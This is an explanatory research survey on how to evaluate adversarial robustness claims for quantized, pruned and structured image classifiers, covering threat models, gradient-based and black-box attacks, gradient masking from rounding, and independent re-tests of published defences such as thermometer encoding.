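# Evaluating adversarial robustness claims for quantized and structured models

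## Robustness claims, attacks and compressed models

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. They run an attack, a search algorithm that looks for a harmful change to each test picture, and publish the percentage of pictures that the network still labels correctly.

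Quantization and pruning shrink a network so that it runs faster or fits on a small device. Quantization rounds the network's numbers to a few allowed values, and pruning deletes some of the numbers. Some researchers have built quantization into a network as a defence against attack. The robustness percentage published for such a network depends on the attack as well as the network, so it means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could do and how hard the attacker tried.

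### Adversarial examples and threat models

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with true label $y$, an adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ that is close to $x$ but has $f(x') \neq y$. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The definition has been stable, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still works with a small, well-crafted change to a real example that makes the model give the wrong output.

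*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple account of why adversarial examples exist. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This total can be large even when each shift is tiny, because $n$ is large. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Shifting every input by 3% of its range moves the sum by more than $90m$. Rounding the weights to nearby values would hardly change that total, which is one reason to doubt that compression alone removes the weakness.

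A threat model is a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, including how close an altered picture must stay to the original. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, argues that without a threat model a robustness claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can simply replace the picture.

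Most work on images limits the attacker's capabilities by bounding the size of $\delta$ under one of three distances, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out. The $L_0$ distance counts how many pixels changed. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of the change. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, so a bound on it lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, each by a little. The usual bound for CIFAR-10 is $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 8/255$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides it by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1, so this bound lets the attacker move each colour value up or down by at most eight steps. Some papers use 0.031, which is nearly the same.

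An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture and all the weights. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or knows only a substitute for it. Carlini and colleagues argue that even a black-box threat model should not assume that the defence algorithm stays secret. They also concede that distance bounds on perturbations match real threats poorly. They still support using these bounds, on the grounds that a model that fails under such a narrow bound will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker.

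Once the threat model is in place, robust accuracy has an exact definition. For test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$\text{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right], \qquad S(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \leq 8/255,\ x+\delta \in [0,1]^d\}.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the network classifies the changed image correctly and 0 if it does not. The minimum runs over every allowed change, so an image scores 1 only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Nobody can compute this by trying every change, because even with whole-number steps, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 options (from −8 to +8), which gives about $10^{3780}$ candidate images.

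### How attacks search

Attacks are shortcuts through that space. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the network's loss $L$ (a number that rises as the answer gets worse) with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

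Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The method is cheap, and its inventors never meant it as a stringent test.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard white-box attack. Its update rule is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

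where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection that returns any value which has strayed outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 and the bound is eight steps. If an update pushes it to 110, the projection puts it back at 108. The search usually starts from a random point in the region, and a careful tester repeats it from several starting points.

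Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This conjecture does not rule out gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are misleading or vanish even though adversarial examples exist. Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence through adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against the current network at each step and adjusts the weights to classify them correctly.

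FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for the most damaging change within it, while minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest change that produces an error. Carlini and Wagner did this by searching for the best balance between the size of the change and the loss. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, alternate between taking a gradient step inside the current budget and adjusting the budget, downwards if the network is already wrong and upwards if it is still right. One run of their attack yields a distance for every image. A tester can then calculate the accuracy at 2/255, 4/255 or any other bound by counting the images whose distance exceeds it, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each bound.

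Other attacks don't use gradients. *Score-based* attacks send inputs to the model and use the probabilities it returns for each class. *Back in Black* (2021) surveys this setting. *Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), introduced a widely used attack of this type, which changes square patches at random positions and keeps the changes that move the scores in the attacker's favor. *Decision-based* attacks use only the final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications towards the original image. Both types of attack can need many queries, and Carlini and colleagues consider more than 100,000 not unusual.

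A transfer attack can search for adversarial examples without querying the target. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that examples made on one network often fool another with different layers or different training data. An attacker can therefore build examples on a substitute model and try them on the target. A tester who generates adversarial examples on the original network and then feeds them to its quantized version is running a transfer attack, even if the two networks are closely related.

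### Quantized, pruned and structured models

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they normally sit in memory as 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point values. Quantizing the weights to $b$ bits replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest of $2^b$ evenly spaced values:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{clip}\left(\text{round}(w/s),\ -2^{b-1},\ 2^{b-1}-1\right).$$

With a spacing $s$ of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow 16. (Some schemes space the values unevenly, but the principle is the same.)

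Weight quantization happens once, before the network is used. Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and they depend on the picture, so they must be quantized again for every input. If only the weights are quantized, the output can still vary smoothly with the pixels, because the weights are constants. Quantizing activations puts a step function between the pixels and the output, so an attacker's small change to the picture may be lost in rounding or move a value to the next step.

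Post-training quantization rounds the values in a trained network, typically after a short calibration run on sample data to choose the spacing. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so that the network learns weights that work well once rounded. This difference affects what a comparison with a full-precision network can show, because post-training quantization starts from a full-precision network with almost the same weights, whereas a network trained with simulated rounding may have learned quite different ones.

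A binary network is the extreme case of quantization. Each weight, and often each activation, is either +1 or −1, and multiplication reduces to comparing bits.

Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest. It can remove scattered individual weights or whole channels, but only removing whole channels reliably makes the model faster on ordinary hardware. Low-rank methods replace a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, while a 1,000 × 50 matrix and a 50 × 1,000 matrix together hold 100,000. Some designs make the activations sparse instead. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a k-winners-take-all layer, which passes the $k$ largest outputs through unchanged and sets all the others to zero.

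"Structured model" covers pruned, low-rank and sparse-activation networks, and also models whose inputs are structured. A graph model, for example, takes a set of nodes and the links between them, such as papers and their citations. Its threat model usually caps the number of links an attacker may add or delete, because a limit of 8/255 makes no sense for a link that either exists or does not. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about yes-or-no features in general and suggest limiting the number of changes. Text is also discrete, and an image attack needs substantial changes to work on a language model.

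### What an attack result measures

Suppose an attack $A$ returns some allowed change for each image. The network may classify that changed image correctly even though another allowed change would have fooled it. The reverse cannot happen: if the attack's change fools the network, the minimum in the definition of robust accuracy is zero for that image. Image by image, then, the score under $A$ is at least the true score, and so is the average:

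$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\right] \ \geq\ \text{RA}(f).$$

Every attack result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound. The bound holds only if the perturbations stay within the threat model and the tester checks them on the network that the claim is about, so errors counted on a full-precision network don't give a bound for its quantized version.

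Carlini and Wagner contrast this with proving a lower bound, which is sound but much harder. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that had been trained with proofs in mind, and reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The proven lower bound was 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy on that test set is known to within 0.64 percentage points. Most networks have no such proven bound. For a CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry's group, Croce and Hein list a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. Their own attacks lowered it to 44.04%, and further attacks could lower it again.

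How far the bound is above the true value depends on how well the attack suits the network. A fixed attack set is a list of attacks chosen without regard to the defence and run unchanged. One example is AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's suite of four attacks. Its PGD variants reduce their step size when progress stalls, but they are not adaptive in the sense used here because they don't use knowledge of how a particular defence works. An adaptive attack is designed against a specific defence. The attacker reads the paper and the code, forms a hypothesis about why existing attacks fail, writes a new loss function or search method to get round the obstacle, and tries again.

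Tramèr and colleagues followed this procedure on thirteen published defences and weakened every one, although nearly all had come with an "adaptive" evaluation. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one, which in effect made it a fixed attack. Fixed sets of attacks are still useful because they need few resources and everyone can run the same set, and Croce and Hein themselves propose theirs as a minimal test.

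Testers who run several attacks should also take the worst result for each image before averaging across images. Suppose a network labels ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 5 to 8. An attacker who can run both succeeds on eight of the ten images, so the network's per-image worst-case accuracy is 20%. A report that lists the attacks separately would show 60% accuracy under each, and readers would naturally take 60% as the network's score.

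The same thing happens in practice, usually on a smaller scale. Croce and Hein ran their four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with k-winners-take-all layers, at a perturbation bound of 0.031. The network had 79.28% accuracy on clean images, and its designers had reported 52.4% under attack.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD variant, cross-entropy loss | 39.99% |
| PGD variant, loss based on score differences | 32.34% |
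| Minimum-distance attack | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| Per-image worst case | 18.50% |

The minimum-distance attack fooled the network on no images, so a tester who ran only that attack would have declared the network perfectly robust. Combining the attacks lowered robust accuracy almost two points below the best single attack's result, a difference of 194 of the 10,000 test images. For many ordinary networks the gain is negligible. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the same study, robust accuracy was 59.54% under the best single attack and 59.53% under the combination. Combining attacks is useful when several of them fail, each on different images.

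### Two ways a report can be unfair

A model can appear robust only because it was tested with a weak attack. Defensive distillation, an early defence that retrains a network on the softened outputs of another, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. The original measurement was accurate for the older attacks but overstated the network's robustness.

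A report can also discredit a model that has done what its designers claimed, for example by using attacks outside the stated threat model. If the designers claim robustness to changes with an $L_2$ size of at most 1.5, adversarial examples found under some other bound do not refute that claim. Carlini and colleagues call such findings important and useful research, but not a break of the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked each defence within its own limits, though they noted that exceeding those limits often makes an attack easy.

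Robustness comparisons can also mislead when the models differ in more than compression. The right baseline for a quantized or pruned network is an uncompressed, full-precision model with the same architecture and training data. If only one of the two had adversarial training, the comparison mostly measures the effect of that training. Comparing results at different perturbation bounds is just as misleading. Croce and Hein found that one classifier, JEM-10, had 47.97% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. If those figures came from two different networks, the gap could be mistaken for a large difference in robustness.

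Using the same attack on a full-precision network and its quantized version does not guarantee a fair comparison. PGD may work well on the full-precision network but stall on the quantized one because rounding makes the gradients less useful. The quantized network then scores higher because PGD failed, even if it is no more robust. For a fair comparison, a tester has to adapt the attack to each network and make it as strong as possible within the same threat model.

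## Why rounding and discontinuities make attacks fail

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient of the loss to decide which way to move each pixel. If a layer rounds its inputs, that gradient can be zero for every pixel, which leaves the attack with no direction in which to move them, even when many adversarial examples exist. An attack can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, though the theory does not establish how often this has happened in published tests.

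### Three forms of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues found three forms of gradient masking in published defences. *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the network contains an operation that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. *Stochastic gradients* vary between runs because the network draws random numbers while it classifies. *Vanishing or exploding gradients* become too small or too large to be useful as they pass back through a very long chain of computations, for example in a defence that first runs an optimisation loop on each picture.

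Rounding shatters gradients, and so does hard sparsity, though less obviously. A k-winners-take-all layer has a gradient almost everywhere, but a tiny shift in the input changes which outputs win, and the old gradient no longer applies. Random pruning makes gradients stochastic. Quantized networks can also have vanishing gradients, which *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) attributes to poor signal propagation through the trained network. A saturated softmax output in a binary network has a similar effect.

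Compression that leaves the activations unrounded, such as weight-only quantization or permanent pruning, does not necessarily mask gradients. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) traces masking in its experiments to quantized activations rather than quantized weights. On fully binarized networks, SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients, did better than an iterated version of FGSM, which suggests that the gradients were unreliable.

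A network can also learn to mask its gradients without any discontinuity in its design. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples with a bound of 16/255. The network had 88.5% accuracy against FGSM at that bound and 0% against PGD. In such networks, the loss along the gradient direction rises sharply near the original image and then falls, so a single large step overshoots the peak. Gomes treats masking as a matter of degree, which suits quantized networks because a designer can round one layer or all of them.

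### A zero gradient on a pixel that can move

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write the rounding of a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 to $k$ evenly spaced levels as

$$q(x) = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}.$$

With $k = 16$ the levels are 0, 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 1, so one step is about 0.067. The graph of $q$ is a staircase with 15 jumps. Its derivative is zero on every stair and does not exist at the jumps. If $F$ is the network that receives the rounded picture $z = q(x)$, the chain rule gives

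$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} L\big(F(q(x)), y\big) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\cdot q'(x_i) = 0.$$

The first factor may be large, but the second is zero, so their product is zero. FGSM then moves each pixel by $\epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(0) = 0$ and returns the original image, while PGD never leaves its random starting point. A tester who relied on these attacks would record almost no loss of accuracy.

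A pixel with the value 0.36 rounds to 5/15, or 0.333, and the next threshold up is 5.5/15, or 0.367. Adding 0.007 moves the pixel over that threshold, so it rounds to 0.400 instead. The attacker has used less than a quarter of an allowance of 8/255 (about 0.031) but changed the network's input by 0.067.

Most pixels are close enough to a threshold to cross it. In units of 1/255, neighbouring thresholds are 17 units apart, and a pixel can cross one if it starts within 8 units on either side. Each threshold therefore covers 16 units, and the 15 thresholds together cover 240 of the 255. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 94% can cross a threshold, and each crossing changes the pixel's rounded value by 17/255, more than twice the bound.

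The 94% includes crossings in both directions, but usually only one direction raises the loss. If that direction is independent of where a pixel sits between its thresholds, about 47% of pixels can cross that way. Those pixels move by 17/255 and the others do not move, so the average shift is 8/255, the same as without rounding. The linear explanation of adversarial examples by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy relies on the sum of many small shifts, which this kind of rounding leaves unchanged on average.

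Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used a similar staircase against CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from the size of gradients at randomly sampled points. He placed a rounding function with 255 steps in front of a network assumed to be highly sensitive to its input. The rounding hardly alters the network's behaviour, but every sampled gradient is zero, so the CLEVER score is misleadingly high. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function continuous, but the samples almost never land on a ramp, so CLEVER still overestimates robustness. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) acknowledges that automatic differentiation cannot supply a gradient for such a staircase.

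### Getting a usable gradient back

**The straight-through estimator.** Quantization-aware training runs into the same zero when it tries to adjust weights. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, describe this as the fundamental challenge of such training. The usual remedy is to round on the forward pass and treat rounding as the identity function on the backward pass. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, implement it as

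$$z = x + \text{stop\_gradient}\,[\,q(x) - x\,].$$

The value of $z$ is $q(x)$, because the two $x$ terms cancel. The software treats the bracket as a constant when it differentiates, so the derivative of $z$ with respect to $x$ is 1. An attacker can use the same device on pixels:

1. Round the current picture, run the network on the rounded picture and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded picture.
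3. Use that gradient, unchanged, as the gradient for the unrounded picture.
4. Take a PGD step, project the result back into the allowed region and repeat with the real rounding.

If raising the pixel at 0.36 increases the loss, a single step of 2/255 takes it to 0.368, past the threshold.

The identity function is a good substitute because rounding matches it on average when random noise is added first. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over one full step. The pixel at 0.36 then rounds to 0.400 in 40% of draws and to 0.333 in the other 60%, which averages to 0.36. The average equals the original pixel value everywhere except near the ends of the range, so the averaged staircase is a straight line with slope 1 between them.

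Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* that, during training, a properly chosen estimator correlates positively with the true gradient of the expected loss. Schoenbauer and colleagues show that many estimators more elaborate than the straight-through one train a network in almost the same way. Both results concern weights, so they make the method plausible for attacks on pixels but don't guarantee that it will work on a particular network.

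**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).** Athalye and colleagues generalised the method to layers that are nothing like the identity. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, so the output doesn't even have the same shape as the input. For a non-differentiable layer $f^i$, the attacker chooses a differentiable function $g$ with $g(x) \approx f^i(x)$ and follows two rules:

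- *Forward:* compute every layer as it is, including $f^i$.
- *Backward:* apply the chain rule as usual, but use the derivative of $g$ in place of the derivative of $f^i$.

The straight-through estimator is the case $g(x) = x$. For rounded pixels, Chen and colleagues used a weighted average of the levels $c_1, \dots, c_k$ instead:

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_{t} c_t\, e^{-\alpha |x - c_t|}}{\sum_{t} e^{-\alpha |x - c_t|}}.$$

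Levels near $x$ receive the most weight. A large $\alpha$ makes the approximation $g$ almost identical to the staircase, so its gradient is again near zero over most of its range. A small $\alpha$ makes $g$ smoother but less accurate.

The attacker should use $g$ only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, their attacks were many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. BPDA also tends to need more iterations than ordinary PGD because each step is slightly wrong.

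**Expectation over transformation (EOT).** A randomized network needs a different repair, because a gradient from one run reflects the random draw as well as the picture. EOT averages over draws. Write $F(x; r)$ for the network's output on picture $x$ with random numbers $r$, and $\bar{F}(x)$ for its average over all draws. Tramèr and colleagues estimate the gradient of that average from $n$ independent draws:

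$$\nabla \bar{F}(x) \approx \frac{\nabla F(x; r_1) + \dots + \nabla F(x; r_n)}{n}.$$

This works only if the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, which requires each run's output to vary fairly smoothly with the picture. The two differ for rounding, because the staircase averaged over noise has slope 1, while the average of the individual slopes is zero. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) lists EOT among the ways to get around the vanishing gradients of heavily quantized networks. That advice is incomplete for a deterministic network, because averaging zeros gives zero, so the attacker must first give the rounding layer a usable gradient.

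*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) proposed a defence that shows how hard it can be to choose a repair. In each layer, the network randomly draws $r$ activations with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their size. It sets the activations that were never drawn to zero and divides each of the others by its probability of being kept, so that each activation's average stays the same. With four activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the smallest is kept with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$, so its value is about 2.9 in roughly a third of the runs and 0 in the rest.

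Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning by averaging ten gradients per step, and reported 0% accuracy at a bound of 0.031. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that this result was wrong because the re-implementation left out a step in which the defence averages its outputs over many runs. With that step restored, the attack made the network give a chosen wrong label less than 50% of the time, even after more than 10,000 iterations. Examples made on the original, unpruned network succeeded 70% of the time.

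That gap suggested a way to attack the correct version. Dhillon and Carlini kept the random pruning on the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass, which is BPDA applied to a random layer, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. So the original conclusion about the defence was right, but the first attack had not established it. Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA supplies an incorrect gradient and often makes attacks worse unless applied very carefully.

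**Finite differences.** An attacker can also estimate the slope from the loss itself, without differentiating anything:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is a change to pixel value $i$ alone. The width $h$ matters a great deal. For the pixel at 0.36, $h = 0.001$ gives zero, because 0.359 and 0.361 round to the same level. With $h = 1/15$ the two test values round to levels two steps apart, and the estimated slope of the rounding function is exactly 1, the value that the straight-through estimator assumes.

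Rounding can leave a network's output unchanged when its input changes slightly, so even an attack that uses no gradients can get stuck. This may explain why *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization* found that ZOO, a gradient-free attack based on very small differences, often failed on fully quantized networks. ZOO also needs many queries, since testing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture separately takes 6,144 queries per step. Attacks such as SPSA use fewer queries by changing all the pixels at once in random directions.

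When a layer's gradients are erratic but not zero, as in k-winners-take-all, Tramèr and colleagues average the gradients at many points around the image. Under pure rounding, those gradients would all be zero, so the attacker has to compare losses instead.

### When rounding really does absorb a perturbation

If a pixel starts further from every rounding threshold than the attacker can move it, it rounds to the same level whatever the attacker does. The defence has then removed the perturbation to that pixel, and a better gradient can't restore it. If pixel values are evenly spread and the perturbation bound is 8/255, this protects only about 6% of pixels with 16 levels, compared with 94% with two levels, where the only threshold is 0.5.

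Coarser rounding isn't automatically better, because a pixel that crosses a threshold moves by the whole range from black to white. For evenly spread pixels, the average shift in the harmful direction is again 8/255. Rounding helps when few pixel values lie near the thresholds. This is true of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because most of its pixels are close to black or white. Chen and colleagues found that in the median MNIST image, an attacker could move only 47 of the 784 pixels to another level.

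Their attacks on rounded inputs, using BPDA, show the difference between datasets:

| Dataset, training and bound | Levels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.3 | 256 | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| | 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 2/255 | 256 | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| | 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% |
| | 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 8/255 | 256 | 87.25% | 45.50% |
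| | 16 | 87.09% | 47.11% |
| | 2 | 74.59% | 34.30% |

The 256-level rows show the networks without added rounding. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 16 levels added at most about 2.5 percentage points, and rounding to two levels greatly reduced the ordinary network's clean accuracy.

The gradient is zero whether there are 2, 16 or 256 levels, so a tester cannot use it to tell whether rounding removes the perturbation or only hides the gradient from the attack. The tester can instead list the levels each pixel can reach within the perturbation bound. If every pixel can reach only one level, the rounded image never changes. If $m$ pixels can each reach two levels and the rest only one, there are $2^m$ possible rounded images, and a network that classifies all of them correctly is provably robust on the original image.

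Chen and colleagues used this to certify 96.43% of 10,000 MNIST test images as robust at a bound of 0.1. At 0.3 they could certify only 4.31%, because most images had more than $2^{25}$ pictures to check. The good MNIST score at 0.3 is therefore reliable only if the attack was strong enough. Where enumeration is impossible, the next best evidence comes from running an attack with a repaired gradient and checking for the usual symptoms of masking, such as black-box attacks that beat white-box ones.

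Rounding inside the network is harder to analyse, because earlier layers have already altered the perturbation. Lin and colleagues compared the first-layer activations of 128 clean CIFAR-10 images with those of their adversarial versions, before and after rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the difference between them when the input bound was small and increased it when the bound exceeded about 3/255. They also found that the difference grows from layer to layer, so a perturbation small enough for rounding to reduce at the first layer may be too large for that by the tenth.

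### Losses that are easy to raise but miss the target

An attack with perfect gradients can still fail if it maximises the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss *consistent* if higher values always mean a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, the network may correctly classify even the image that maximises it.

Cross-entropy, the usual choice of loss, depends only on the probability of the true class, so it can be lower for a wrong answer than for a right one. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class 40% and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. The answer is right, and the loss is 0.92. If the network instead gives the true class 45% and one other class 55%, the answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. The highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score avoids this problem, because it is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake.

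Tramèr and colleagues found a more serious case in a defence that uses one detector per class and picks the class whose detector scores highest. Its designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, adding 4 to every score raises that wrong-class score from 3 to 7 without changing the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to all the others, which lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

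An attacker can make a similar mistake with a quantized network by maximising the loss of its full-precision version. That loss is smooth and easy to maximise, but the image that maximises it may fall on the harmless side of a rounding threshold in the quantized network. BPDA guards against this by computing the loss on the quantized network itself in the forward pass.

An attack can succeed even if its loss is inconsistent with the model's decision rule. The EMPIR defence takes a majority vote among one full-precision and two low-precision networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, knowing that it did not match the vote. The average can be wrong while the vote is right, for example when one network gives a wrong class 98% probability and the other two each favour the right class by 55% to 45%. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5% at a bound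 of 0.031. If it had failed, the mismatch would have been an obvious thing to fix before crediting the defence with any robustness.

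## Independent attacks on published defences

The people who design a defence usually run the first attack on it. If that attack fails because a gradient is zero or the loss is badly chosen, they publish a robustness figure that is too high and may have no way of noticing. Outsiders can check the figure by attacking the same network within the same threat model. Since 2017, researchers have checked published defences this way, several at a time, and most of the figures were far too high.

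### Three rounds of re-testing

In their 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence, rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

The second batch came from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Athalye and colleagues examined the nine accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely, leaving between 0% and 9% accuracy. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% on handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for the other two defences, both forms of adversarial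 training. Mądry's method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031, and a variant of it kept 15% at 0.015.

By 2020 designers were testing their defences more carefully, and Tramèr and colleagues examined whether the new tests were good enough. They weakened thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences using only well-known techniques. One was an ensemble, a group of networks that classify together, trained so that its members would make different mistakes. Its designers had run ten-step attacks and reported 48.4% accuracy at a bound of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps reduced it further, to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. An attack that starts from a misclassified image, as the Boundary Attack does, reduced it to 0%. Nothing in this ensemble seemed likely to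 mask gradients, and most of the reported robustness came from stopping the attack too early.

Thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning, k-winners-take-all and EMPIR are the re-tested defences most similar to quantized and pruned models. Their original evaluations were flawed in different ways.

### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding quantizes the input. It replaces each pixel value $x$ with a string of $l$ ones and zeros, in which digit $k$ is

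$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds. The designers based the encoding on the linear explanation of adversarial examples, in which many small changes to the input add up in a weighted sum. Each digit in the encoding has its own weight, so the network's response to a pixel's value does not have to be linear.

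The digits jump from 0 to 1, so ordinary PGD cannot compute a useful gradient with respect to the pixel. The designers therefore wrote their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which works on the encoded inputs. On CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031, a network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA. Adversarial training with seven steps of the same attack raised this to 80%, compared with 47% for Mądry's method without the encoding.

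The designers' own results already showed that LS-PGA missed adversarial examples that a less informed attacker could find. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%. An attacker who has the weights can run the same transfer attack, so white-box accuracy could not have been higher than 67%.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA, the method that runs the real layer forwards and differentiates a smooth substitute backwards. Their substitute for each digit was

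$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big),$$

which rises with slope 1 once $x$ has passed the threshold. For a pixel at 0.66, the first six digits have slope 1 and the last four have slope 0, so the estimated gradient is the sum of the gradients for the six digits that are already on:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \sum_{k\,:\,k/l < x} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}.$$

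This guide is crude. For example, it ignores the seventh digit, the next one that would switch on if the pixel became brighter. Even so, the attack cut the encoded network's accuracy without adversarial training to 1% at a bound of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, no better than a standard network with no defence.

Athalye and colleagues first ran LS-PGA on the adversarially trained version and got the same 80% accuracy as the designers. BPDA then lowered the accuracy to 30%. Reproducing the original figure showed that they had not built a weaker network by mistake.

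The encoded network's 30% accuracy is well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. Adversarial training prepares a network for the attack used during training, and LS-PGA was a weak one, so the network never learned to resist stronger attacks. Evaluating the network with LS-PGA then hid this weakness.

Another of the nine papers used a simpler form of input quantization, reducing the number of bits per pixel, as a baseline. Athalye and colleagues also bypassed this with BPDA, using the identity function as the substitute.

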